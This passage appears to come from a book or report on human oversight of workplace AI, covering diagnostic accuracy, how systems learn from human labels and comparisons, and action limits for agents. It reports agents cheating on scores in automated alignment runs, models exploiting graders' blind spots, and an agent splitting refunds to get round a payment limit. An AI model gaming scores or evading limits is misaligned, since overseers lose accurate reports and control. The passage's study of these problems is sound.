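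The participants who kept control in Bartling and colleagues' experiment gave up earnings of their own, but at work the consequences of keeping control often fall on someone else. If a doctor insists on making a diagnosis that a system would make more accurately, the patient bears most of the harm. Someone's willingness to pay to keep a decision is a reason to leave it with them when little else is at stake, but it is a poor reason to accept worse outcomes for other people.

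### Skill and professional identity

People stay good at a job by doing it, so workers who no longer handle the ordinary cases may be unable to take over when the system fails. They may also lose part of what made them feel like underwriters or radiologists.

Lee and colleagues offer some support for this, mostly about learning. One physician found the tools too opaque to learn from during training, and learned to use them only after developing independent judgement in other ways. A radiologist said experts and trainees needed to see different things but got the same display. A crew member at a restaurant or shop chain where software assigned the work missed the contact with managers and colleagues, which had been one way people learned the job. These are individual accounts, and the researchers did not measure anyone's skill.

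Logg and colleagues' experiment with national security professionals shows that professional confidence has a drawback. The professionals' experience may have made them better at many things, but it did not help them recognise good advice.

Workers can also get practice without having the final say, which weakens the case for leaving decisions with them. A trainee doctor could write down a diagnosis before seeing the system's answer, compare the two, and learn from the difference, even if the hospital always acted on the system's answer. The hospital would have to pay for the extra time. The employee in the shop's "decide" setting has full authority over refunds but gets almost no practice. A worker who is worried about skill should therefore ask for a share of the work, which a right of approval does not provide.

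### Jobs and bargaining power

Control that makes workers necessary is valuable to them whether or not it improves decisions. If a shop cannot issue a refund until an employee confirms it, the shop needs employees, and they can bargain over pay and conditions in a way that staff who only watch a screen cannot. Some workers in the WORKBank interviews feared being replaced.

The interviews by Lee and colleagues suggest how bargaining power can shift. Once the recruiting director's team treated the system's recommendation as the starting point, anyone who disagreed had to argue against it. But the supply chain analyst's complaint about workers who ignored the system shows that those workers still had some power, because the plan depended on their compliance. Lee and colleagues did not examine whether such power saves jobs.

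An approval step is probably a weak way to protect a job. If employees confirm 99% of refunds, head office can use that record to argue that the step changes almost nothing and to justify removing both the step and the people. Authority over individual refunds also gives employees no say in how many staff the shop keeps. To influence that, they need a say in whether and where the organisation uses the system, which is closer to human-in-command than human-in-the-loop. Lee and colleagues note that workers often have little opportunity to take part in such decisions.

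Customers may object to job protection, in any form, as a reason for control, because they wait longer and pay more if the shop keeps a step only to preserve someone's job. Workers are entitled to defend their jobs, but an organisation that presents such a step as a safeguard misleads the people the step is supposed to protect.

### When the system is more accurate than the worker

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system works through a case in steps, as doctors do, and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, order tests, debate the results and check one another before the system gives a final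 answer.

박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article on a Korean news site, reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

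An earlier version of the research, from 2025, compared the system with 21 physicians who could not use such aids. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this removed the resources doctors normally rely on and that the sample was too small for broad conclusions. The newer comparison partly answers this objection, since the system still led physicians who had references by 47 percentage points. But in a hospital, specialists or whole teams would handle cases this difficult, as TechCrunch pointed out in a comment reported by 박. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. A study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston is to follow.

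A study that *Science* published in April 2026 had a similar result. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel gave an OpenAI model a series of tests, including cases of real patients whom the emergency department had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Hospitals probably already have access to systems that diagnose many cases better than a generalist working alone.

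In such a hospital, the premise that a person will correct more errors than they introduce looks doubtful. Of 100 difficult cases, the system gets 83 right and 17 wrong. Suppose a doctor with references gets 36% right, and is as likely to be right where the system fails as where it succeeds. If the doctor replaced the system's answer at every disagreement, they would correct about 6 of the 17 errors and spoil about 53 of the 83 right answers. To break even, the doctor would have to make all 6 corrections and accept the system's answer in nearly nine out of ten of the disagreements where it was right. If the same cases are hard for both, the doctor would be able to correct fewer than 6 errors.

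The argument from mistakes therefore does not justify letting this doctor override the system whenever they disagree. It still supports an override when the doctor knows something the system doesn't, such as a symptom the patient mentioned in the corridor and nobody recorded, though the doctor can often give the system that fact and ask again instead. It also supports keeping the power to switch the system off, because a high average score on one set of cases does not rule out a sudden run of failures on another.

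The other reasons do not depend on the doctor being the better diagnostician, so greater accuracy affects them in different ways:

- **Answering for the result:** This reason survives, since the system is still wrong in 17 of the 100 cases and someone has to face those patients. But a doctor who overrides a correct answer will have more to explain than one who accepts a wrong answer, so better accuracy strengthens the case for moving accountability to the hospital.
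- **The value of deciding:** Doctors may value the decision as much as ever, but the price to patients rises with the gap in accuracy. At 83% against 36%, it would be hard to defend. Where the system is only slightly better, or where the patient's own preferences determine which treatment is best, the price may be small or nothing.
- **Skill:** The hospital still needs people who can work when the system is down or faces a kind of case it has never met. This justifies paying for practice, without giving the trainee's answer priority.
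- **Jobs and bargaining power:** This reason becomes stronger, because a more accurate system is a more credible replacement. It remains a reason for workers to seek a say over how the hospital uses the system.

A hospital in this position would have good reason to let its generalists add missing facts, reopen a case on a patient's behalf and stop the system if its results get worse, but little reason to make them approve every diagnosis. Its staff would also have good reason to demand a say in where the system is used.

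## How learning systems depend on human labels and feedback

Machine learning systems often learn from an organisation's staff, who can point to this when they want a say in how a system is used. A shop's refund system trained on 40,000 old claims roughly reproduces the judgement of the employees who settled them, and it will get worse as products and customers change unless somebody keeps labelling new claims. But the shop decides what to do with those labels, and it may be able to get them elsewhere.

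### Where human judgement enters

Someone has to define the categories before anyone can label a claim. The shop has to decide whether the possible answers are only "pay" and "refuse" or also "ask for a photograph", and whether a scratched box counts as damage. It also has to choose what to treat as the right answer. Past decisions are convenient, but they record what the staff did, and the staff may have been more generous in December. *Implementing employee interest along the Machine Learning Pipeline*, a guide for employee representatives by Hondrich and Mollen, discusses software that measures productivity by how many messages co-workers send each other. Two colleagues who sit opposite each other and talk would appear idle. More careful labelling can't fix this, because the number of messages is the wrong measure of productivity.

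People attach labels to the examples a system learns from. Training treats every label as correct, so if employees often refuse valid claims for chipped crockery, the system learns to refuse them too. The usual test won't reveal the problem, because the claims kept back for testing were labelled by the same employees. A system that copied their mistake would even score better than one that avoided it. Getting people to label consistently also takes work. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) observed researchers who build systems that interpret images, and found that the standards for one test dataset depended on less visible work to maintain cooperation.

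Many tasks have no single right answer. A company could reply to a complaint about a kettle in hundreds of acceptable ways, so developers usually show people two replies and ask which is better.

Once the system is running, employees correct its live decisions. An override settles the immediate case, but it serves as a new label only if someone collects it and trains the system on it. Hondrich and Mollen recommend setting up mechanisms so that feedback "can actually have an impact" on the system. Without them, the system could keep repeating a mistake that an employee has already corrected.

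Finally, people have to provide new labels when conditions change. If the shop starts selling phones, it needs labels for claims unlike any in the old data. If it extends the return period from 30 days to 60, the claims may look the same as before, but some of the old labels are now wrong. Retraining on recent records may not solve this, because a system that settled most of last year's claims also produced most of last year's records and would be learning from its own decisions. Hondrich and Mollen warn that this effect can accumulate over repeated retraining, for example until job-matching software consistently favours certain groups of employees.

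### Training on comparisons

To learn from comparisons, developers need a way to turn "this reply is better than that one" into numbers. The standard method, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952, gives each item a score and makes the chance of preferring one item a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))
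```

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores four points higher, the chance is 98%.

Training a language model this way usually takes four steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one. Developers repeat this for thousands of prompts or more.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the reward model put the chosen reply one point behind, it gave the person's choice only a 27% chance, and the penalty is about 1.3. If it put the chosen reply four points ahead, the penalty is about 0.02 and its weights barely change.
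4. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A further penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and applies the same formula to the language model itself.

After step 2, the reward model can score millions of replies without anyone reading them, so a limited number of human choices can shape behaviour on a huge range of prompts. Any biases in those choices spread just as widely. For example, if the people comparing replies slightly favoured long ones, the language model can raise its score by writing longer and longer replies, well past the length those people would have tolerated.

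Comparisons also leave out things a labeller might want to express. They determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and no score means "good enough to send". A labeller shown two rude replies can pick the less rude one but can't reject both unless the developer adds that option. The scores also hide disagreement between labellers. If half want an apology first and half want the reply to get straight to the refund, the two replies end up with equal scores, as they would if no labeller had a preference.

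### Asking about the uncertain cases

Labelling takes time, so it makes sense to ask for the most useful labels. In active learning, the developer trains a system on a small labelled set, runs it on unlabelled cases, and asks people to label the cases where its predictions are least certain. If the refund system gives three claims a 97%, 52% and 8% chance of being valid, an employee labels the second. The developer adds that label to the training data, retrains the system and repeats the process.

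Choosing which claims to ask about can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the right rule were to pay every claim below some amount, and the shop had 1,000 unlabelled claims sorted by size. The system could ask an employee about the middle claim, then the middle of whichever half still contains the cut-off, and so on, finding the cut-off in about ten questions. Labelling claims at random could take hundreds. The reduction is usually smaller in practice because real rules are more complicated and employees sometimes answer wrongly.

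Active learning sends employees the claims the system is uncertain about, so it misses the system's confident mistakes. If the system has learned to pay whenever a message mentions a gift, it may give such claims a 98% chance of being valid, and no employee will check them. Employees also often disagree about the uncertain claims, so the shop may spend its budget on labels that a different employee would have reversed. Adding some randomly chosen claims helps catch confident mistakes and gives the shop a fair estimate of the system's error rate, which the uncertain claims alone would exaggerate.

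### When reviewers pass the errors on

When corrections to live decisions are used as labels, their reliability depends on the people making the corrections. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers check every case but catch only 30 of the errors. Based on these corrections, the organisation reports an error rate of 3%, when the true rate is 10%.

The organisation then retrains the system on the reviewed cases. The 30 corrections are useful training examples, but the other 70 errors enter the training data as correct answers, approved by a reviewer. If the new version reproduces the reviewed answers perfectly, it will be wrong on 7% of similar cases, but it will appear to make no mistakes when checked against those answers.

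After that, the system slowly improves if the reviewers miss errors at random, because they catch another 30% each time. But if they missed the 70 because that kind of error looks right to them, they will keep missing it.

| Round | True error if reviewers catch 30% every time | Measured error | True error if reviewers keep missing the same kinds | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10% | 3% |
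| 2 | 7% | 2.1% | 7% | 0% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 1.5% | 7% | 0% |

The last two columns are probably more realistic, since obvious errors are the easiest to catch. They also show the more dangerous case, because the organisation would see its measured error fall to zero and might reasonably conclude that it no longer needs reviewers.

A blind audit can expose the gap. An auditor picks 200 of the original cases at random and decides each one without seeing the system's answer or the reviewer's. A reliable auditor should find about 20 errors, give or take eight, and the records should show that reviewers caught about six of them. The organisation can then estimate how many errors its 3% figure misses. The audit costs more per case than ordinary review because the auditor has to do the whole job each time.

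### Answers that never arrive

Sometimes the system's own decision prevents anyone from learning the right answer. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and a lender's system approves 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600 approved, 570 (95%) repay. The lender can't tell how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, because its records would be the same whether the number was 360 or 200. If the system wrongly treats people with short job histories as bad risks, it refuses nearly all of them, so the new data used for retraining contain hardly any evidence of the mistake.

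Letting staff overrule some refusals gives the lender, at best, a partial picture of whether refused applicants would have repaid. An officer who approves a refused applicant presumably has a reason to think that person will pay, so good results from such loans are weak evidence about everyone else. Lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random gives better evidence. If 36 out of 40 repay, the lender learns that it has probably been turning away a lot of good customers. If the loans are £1,000 each and nothing is recovered from the other four, the lender loses £4,000, and four people are left with debts they could not pay.

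The refund system has a one-sided version of this problem. Customers with a valid claim tend to complain when the shop refuses it, while those who get a refund they didn't deserve rarely report it. If the shop's system learns mainly from complaints, it will gradually approve more refunds.

### Who does the labelling

Many labels are by-products of other work. The shop's employees were settling claims, and may not have known that their decisions would be used to train a model. Other labels come from people hired to produce them, often through a contractor.

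*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI model trained on comparisons made by a team of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of this small group and also their own, since they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases. OpenAI also decided which outputs the contractors compared and what counted as better.

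Pay for human input varies widely. In January 2023, *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, paid experienced researchers $150 an hour for ideas. Low pay does not necessarily make a label wrong, but a contractor who pays by the item, or sets a high daily target, gives people a reason to answer quickly and to avoid raising doubts about the instructions. Labellers may then fail to report a category that makes no sense, even though they are best placed to notice it.

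Disagreement between labellers is only partly noise, but employers often treat it as noise and settle it by majority vote. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied expert labellers and traced 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the text, which a second look can correct. In 23% the experts expected different things to happen in practice, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. A majority vote in those cases adopts one side's judgement. If three of five employees would pay for a scratched box, recording "60% pay" instead of "pay" preserves the disagreement, and the shop can then settle the policy openly.

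### Feedback without people

Developers have been finding ways to use less human feedback, such as having another model compare replies. In "Constitutional AI", a method Anthropic published in 2022, people wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used them to pick the less harmful of two replies. Human judgement still enters through the principles, but a few people can write those in a week, and the labellers whose choices the principles replace lose whatever influence they had.

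Training can teach a model to exploit an AI grader's blind spots, just as it can teach a model to exploit a human labeller's preference for long replies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produces what an AI grader will rate highly, at the expense of what the user meant. This is one commentator's impression of a new model, and he had no access to OpenAI's training process.

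In weak supervision, a less capable model supplies the labels for a more capable one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research how to do this well, and the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents' methods scored 0.97 on a chat dataset, where 1.0 would match a model trained on the true labels, at a cost of about $18,000. This is strong evidence that models can be trained with far fewer human labels, though calculating the score still required true labels.

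Training may need no human labels when a computer can check the answers, for example by running tests on a program or using a proof checker. The system can then practise on millions of problems. People still decide which tests to write and which theorems to state, and the system can exploit gaps in the tests. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents worked to raise a score. The agents sometimes cheated blatantly, and the score often failed to capture the purpose of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, and researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression.

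Software in the refund system can check that a payment matches the price on the order, but it can't check in the same way whether a customer who dropped a vase while unpacking it deserves half the money back.

### Automated researchers and what people still supply

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues shows how much work machines can take over once people have decided what to measure. It covered ten kinds of alignment failure, meaning behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to fix a small open model. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After another model had checked the code against the rules, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents repeated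 this cycle for up to 48 hours.

A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the several benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve results on even one. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for telling users what they want to hear) and 96% (for exploiting a flawed measure of success). They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

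For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. That advantage doesn't as easily explain why starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference.

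In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues contrast this with two published training efforts that used about 300,000 preference pairs and over 1.4 million human comparisons. The contrast somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since the early version had already had some relevant training and the test covered only the ten chosen failures. Even so, developers probably won't keep needing millions of human comparisons.

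In the study, people still chose or built the benchmarks, and the agents searched for methods. An agent has nothing to work towards when nobody has yet noticed or measured a failure. People also had to care whether the scores were honest. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same trained model to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, though the study notes that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

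### Where human judgement is still the standard

Some questions have answers that no test can check. TASTE has models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and treats experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answer. Anthropic's summary explains that human judgment is the only ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify, even though people often disagree.

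Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by a model. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only strongly confident judgements. The finished benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one confident researcher scored a proposal at least two points out of five above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs would often score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

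Some of the models' errors had superficial causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. The human standard also has weaknesses. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the web forum LessWrong objected that the raters had only about ten minutes per proposal, and the published schedule confirms this, allowing 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. A low score on TASTE therefore means that a model doesn't share these researchers' fairly quick opinions, and nobody has tested whether those opinions identify the better research.

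*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark with a similar name, gave a very different result. It fixed the research problem and measured how well models chose experiments by the score they eventually reached. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best of at least two human experts per task and needed less than half the computing power to match their results. Both benchmarks concern research judgement, but TasteVal has a measurable outcome. The contrast suggests that learning systems depend on people longest where results are slow, rare or impossible to measure, although the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and models.

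Much office work has no automatic score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

The problem of the 70 missed errors returns when human judgement is the standard. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues expect hard-to-supervise work to contain undetected systematic errors, whether people or agents trained on human data do it. Errors that share a cause do not cancel out, so a hundred studies that agree may be little more reliable than one.

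### "It needs our feedback, so we control it"

The refund system largely depends on labels from the shop's employees, at least for now, but this does not by itself show that they control it.

Suppose ten employees produced the 40,000 labels, and on Monday all ten refuse to label any more. On Tuesday the system settles claims as it did the week before, because its weights already reflect their earlier labels. Its decisions will get worse as the shop's products change, but that may take months. An employee with a working off-switch could stop the system the same afternoon. Withholding labels is too slow to prevent a bad refund, so it does not amount to control.

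Labels also do not determine how anyone uses the system. An employee can label every claim carefully and still have no say in whether the shop raises the payment limit from £50 to £500, or uses the same data to rank staff by how often they refuse claims. Deliberately mislabelling claims might change what the system does, but it would harm customers and still give the employee no authority over the system.

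Labellers have some bargaining power, depending on how easily the organisation could replace them. One of ten shop employees has little, because each contributes only a tenth of the labels and the shop could hire a contractor or try an AI grader. Specialists whose field changes quickly and whose work no test can score have much more if they act together. They could use that power to demand authority over the system, but they would still have to negotiate for it.

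Hondrich and Mollen want employee representatives involved at every stage, from defining the problem to retraining, but admit that this ideal may be hard to put into practice. Some organisations give staff a larger part. In some Danish ones, case workers evaluate and retrain the models they use. The equivalent for the shop's employees would be the right to choose the test that a new version must pass, and to keep the old version running if the new one fails.

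## How an organisation decides what a system may do alone

An organisation must decide what a system may do before it can choose a sensible test for a new version. It can set those limits without knowing how the system reaches its answers, by controlling where the system works, what goes in and what comes out. Researchers call this envelopment, a term from factory robotics.

### From the robot's work area to five limits

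A factory robot's work envelope is the space its arm or tool can reach. Factories mark this area with stripes on the floor and keep people out of it, so the robot does not need to recognise people.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives the example of a dishwasher, which works because someone built a closed box around a simple machine. A humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink would have to judge every object it picked up. Robbins (2019) points out in *AI and the path to envelopment* that the robot might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

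Robbins extends the idea from physical space to software, arguing that people can accept a system whose reasoning they can't follow if they know five things about it: where it operates, what data it was trained on, what inputs it takes, what outputs it can produce and what it is for. In *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) treat these as five kinds of envelope. The shop could set all five for its refund system.

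| Limit | What it settles | For the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the system works | Online orders for homeware, less than 60 days old, with the claim in English |
| Training data | What it learns from | 40,000 claims that staff settled, after a check for unusual generosity in December; no learning from live claims |
| Input | What it takes in | The order record, the customer's message and up to three photographs, but no web links or browsing history |
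| Output | What it may do | Ask for a photograph, pay up to £50 or pass the claim to an employee; it can't refuse a claim |
| Function | What it is for | Settling refund claims, and never ranking staff or picking customers for advertising |

If the shop starts selling phones, the boundary requires employees to handle phone claims until the system has learned from suitable examples. The output limit matters most here, because customers can write anything in a message. Robbins explains why with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It could take in live video from all over the world and still do no harm, because it can only output a legal move. A driverless car also faces endless inputs, but its outputs can kill people. A city would have to keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off its roads to envelop the car fully.

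Robbins sets a strict standard, concluding that it is unethical to use a machine whose envelope is too hard to build. Regulators have since allowed driverless taxis in several cities without clearing the streets, so in practice people also accept a good record as evidence.

Robbins acknowledges that envelopment doesn't settle whether a system is good at its job, or whether a machine should do that job at all. He thinks people deserve reasons when a lender turns them down, and would rather bar opaque systems from such decisions than look for ways to explain their outputs. Limiting each part of a system also doesn't guarantee that the parts are safe together. A refund agent with one tool that can only read customer records and another that can only send emails could use both to send a customer's address to a stranger.

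One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It seems safe because if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, provided that the operators still listen as carefully as they did before they had the software.

### The Danish Business Authority

The fullest account of envelopment in an office comes from the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 staff. It keeps a register of roughly 809,000 companies, which file about 292,000 annual statements a year, and checks their filings for mistakes and fraud. In 2017 the agency set up a machine learning lab with its own data scientists to control costs and keep the knowledge in-house.

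Asatiani and colleagues studied eight of the lab's projects. Between August 2018 and October 2020 they held 21 interviews with 14 people, and a doctoral student on the research team spent about every other workday at the agency and kept a diary.

Four of the models estimated the risk of fraud by newly registered companies, bankruptcy, and two kinds of accounting violation. Three others helped with paperwork. One checked whether a company's founding document was signed, one read the text on photographed identity documents, and one suggested the right industry code for companies, a quarter of which had the wrong one. The eighth was meant to recommend content on the agency's website.

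Four groups divided the work:

1. Case workers, the officials who handle registrations and statements, usually proposed the problem and explained it to the lab.
2. The lab built a prototype with them to find out whether machine learning could solve it.
3. A steering committee decided which models would go into use, and when.
4. The implementation unit, made up of outside consultants, put the approved models into operation and maintained the software.

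The case workers remained responsible for whether a model's answers were right. They evaluated the model while it was in use and had it retrained when necessary.

For some models, the lab suggested a threshold, such as the estimated chance of fraud at which the model flags a company, and case workers could raise or lower it. They could also "mute" a model to keep its output out of their work. They once muted a model whose output they found useless, and the lab took it down for retraining. A team leader at the lab called the power to mute a model or change its threshold "a major cultural factor" in getting staff to adopt the technology. Because they could stop a model altogether, the case workers had more control than people in the forecasting experiments, who settled for a very small say over an algorithm.

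### How limits made opaque models usable

The agency wanted to explain its decisions, but some of its best models were neural networks that nobody could explain. It compensated by limiting what surrounded the models.

The lab set a boundary for the signature model after an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal and the model classified it as a signed document. The model had learned only from scans and photographs of documents, so its answer to anything else was unpredictable. The lab added a filter that removes other pictures before they reach the model. It also built many small, loosely connected models so that a fault in one would be less likely to spread.

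The agency ruled out models that keep training on live cases. Each model stays the same until people retrain it, which takes more work but gives them a chance to notice what has changed. One case worker recalled a wave of fraud involving bakeries. A model that kept looking for bakeries would have been little use once the fraudsters had moved on to flowers or computers.

Control of inputs mattered most for identity documents, because people photographed them in any light and at any angle. The software read them badly until the lab found a way to rotate the images. The signature model's output is a probability, and a case worker looks at the document before rejecting it. If the company asks why, the case worker can say that the signature is missing, without mentioning the neural network.

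This reasoning works well for signatures, since anyone can check the answer at a glance. It works less well for the fraud model, which is also hard to explain, because nobody can tell from a register entry whether a new company will turn out to be fraudulent. Case workers can investigate the companies the model flags, but they may never find out about the ones it missed.

A case worker at the agency also verified every decision that a customer-facing model suggested, which probably did more than the other safeguards. In the shop's terms, these models never left the "draft" setting. The case is therefore good evidence that an organisation can safely take advice from a model it can't explain, but it provides little evidence on letting such a model decide. The study doesn't report how often case workers disagreed with a model, so it's unclear how much their verification achieved. This matters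 more because, according to the lab's team leader, the agency would legally need to present only the human's decision in court.

### How far one agency's experience goes

Asatiani and colleagues can describe how the agency set its limits but can't show that the limits reduced errors, because they had no agency without such limits to compare it with and couldn't follow the long-term effects. They also never saw anyone discuss the function limit, probably because the law already specified what each system was for. A private company has no such law and might be strongly tempted to use a model for new purposes.

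Most of the people the researchers interviewed built or managed the models. Only four were case workers, two of them from outside the agency, and none represented the affected companies. The researchers also chose an unusual agency, picking it because it was advanced and committed to explaining its systems. According to the IT University of Copenhagen's *Seks bud fra en forsker* (2023), the European Commission considers the agency's practice in ethical data governance for AI the most advanced in the EU's public sector.

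Later work shows that the agency turned its habits into formal procedures. Nagbøl and Müller (2020), in *X-RAI*, describe four forms that became mandatory for every model the lab develops. Before a model goes into use, staff must write down what counts as success or failure, when they will first evaluate it, and under what conditions they will retrain or mute it. At each evaluation, a case worker who would normally do the task checks the model's answers. Staff also record the current threshold, its history and the reason for any change. Those at the meeting then decide whether to keep the model running, retrain it or shut it down.

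The agency had 22 AI systems in use by 2021. *Designing a Risk Assessment Tool for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Nagbøl, Müller and Krancher, describes how the first of the four forms grew into a three-part risk assessment. The future users describe the good and bad consequences of each kind of right and wrong answer, and the data scientists describe the model. The two groups then meet to answer questions such as whether the model is free from discriminating biases, and the model can't be used if any answer is "no". The researchers say they couldn't compare results with and without the tool, and warn that it could create a false sense of security if people treat the assessment as a one-off.

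*The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes how the agency keeps evaluating its systems once they are in use. The agency funded this later research with 956,657 kroner, according to the IT University of Copenhagen. Researchers who knew the agency well have produced nearly all the evidence about it, some of them with its money. Their familiarity with the agency gave them exceptional access, but an independent audit of the models' errors would be more convincing.

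### Sorting an agent's actions

All of the agency's models estimated, read or recommended something, but an agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow, so its output limit has to cover many more actions. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI says the main challenge is containing the damage from a wrong decision, for instance by using several specialised agents instead of one with full access (*Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, Business Standard, 2026).

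A policy can sort actions by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it in time, and whether it reaches people outside the organisation. For the shop's refund agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Worst likely harm | Can staff undo it? | Reaches outsiders? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order named in a claim | Very small | Nothing to undo | No | Permitted |
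| Ask the customer for a photograph in a standard message | Slight annoyance | No | Yes | Permitted |
| Refund up to £50 to the original card | £50 | Sometimes | Yes | Permitted, up to £2,000 a day in total |
| Refund more than £50 | Up to the price of the order | Sometimes | Yes | Approval only |
| Send a refund to a new bank account | The whole payment, if the claim is a fraud | Rarely | Yes | Approval only |
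| Reply to a customer who reports an injury | Distress or a lawsuit | No | Yes | Approval only |
| Delete order records | Loss of evidence for many claims | Only from a backup | No | Forbidden |
| Change its own limits or switch off its log | No clear maximum | Perhaps not | Possibly | Forbidden |

An organisation can't set the rule by simply adding up the three answers. A request for a photograph goes to an outsider and can't be taken back, but it hardly matters. Deleting records happens inside the shop, but it could be a disaster. Nagbøl and colleagues had a similar difficulty in Denmark. They planned to calculate a risk score for each system, as a Canadian government tool does, but gave this up because the questions depended too much on context and on one another.

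Small actions also add up. A thousand wrong refunds of £50 cost £50,000, and an agent could get round the £50 limit by paying a £120 claim in three parts. The shop therefore needs limits per order and per day as well as per payment. It also needs a rule for actions that nobody thought to list, and the safe rule is to require approval.

Whether staff can undo an action depends on how soon they notice it. A shop can correct a wrong price on its website in a minute, but 200 customers may have bought at that price before anyone notices. A delay before an action takes effect can make it reversible, so a shop that holds each refund for an hour could reasonably let the system issue larger ones alone.

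Few actions should require human approval, because approving them takes staff time and people who have to do it too often may stop reading what they approve. The organisation must also build the limits into its software, since an agent may fail to follow a written policy.

### Trying the system before it counts

The table sets out what the shop would let the agent do if the agent were reliable. To test this, the shop can start in shadow mode, in which the agent decides real claims but its decisions have no effect. Employees handle the same claims as usual, without seeing the agent's decisions, and someone later compares those decisions with the employees' own.

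When the system and staff disagree in shadow mode, either may be wrong, so an experienced colleague should audit the disputed claims blind. The audit should also include a random sample of claims on which they agreed, since the system may have copied the staff's mistakes.

Shadow mode works better for classifiers than for agents. If a shadow agent decides to ask for a photograph, the customer never receives the request, so the test ends there. The shop can let the agent continue with a simulated customer, but real customers will do things that the simulated one doesn't.

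### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the shop checks 300 of the system's answers and finds no serious errors, such as paying out on a forged receipt. A manager might be tempted to conclude that serious errors almost never happen. But if the true rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 is:

```
(1 − p)^300
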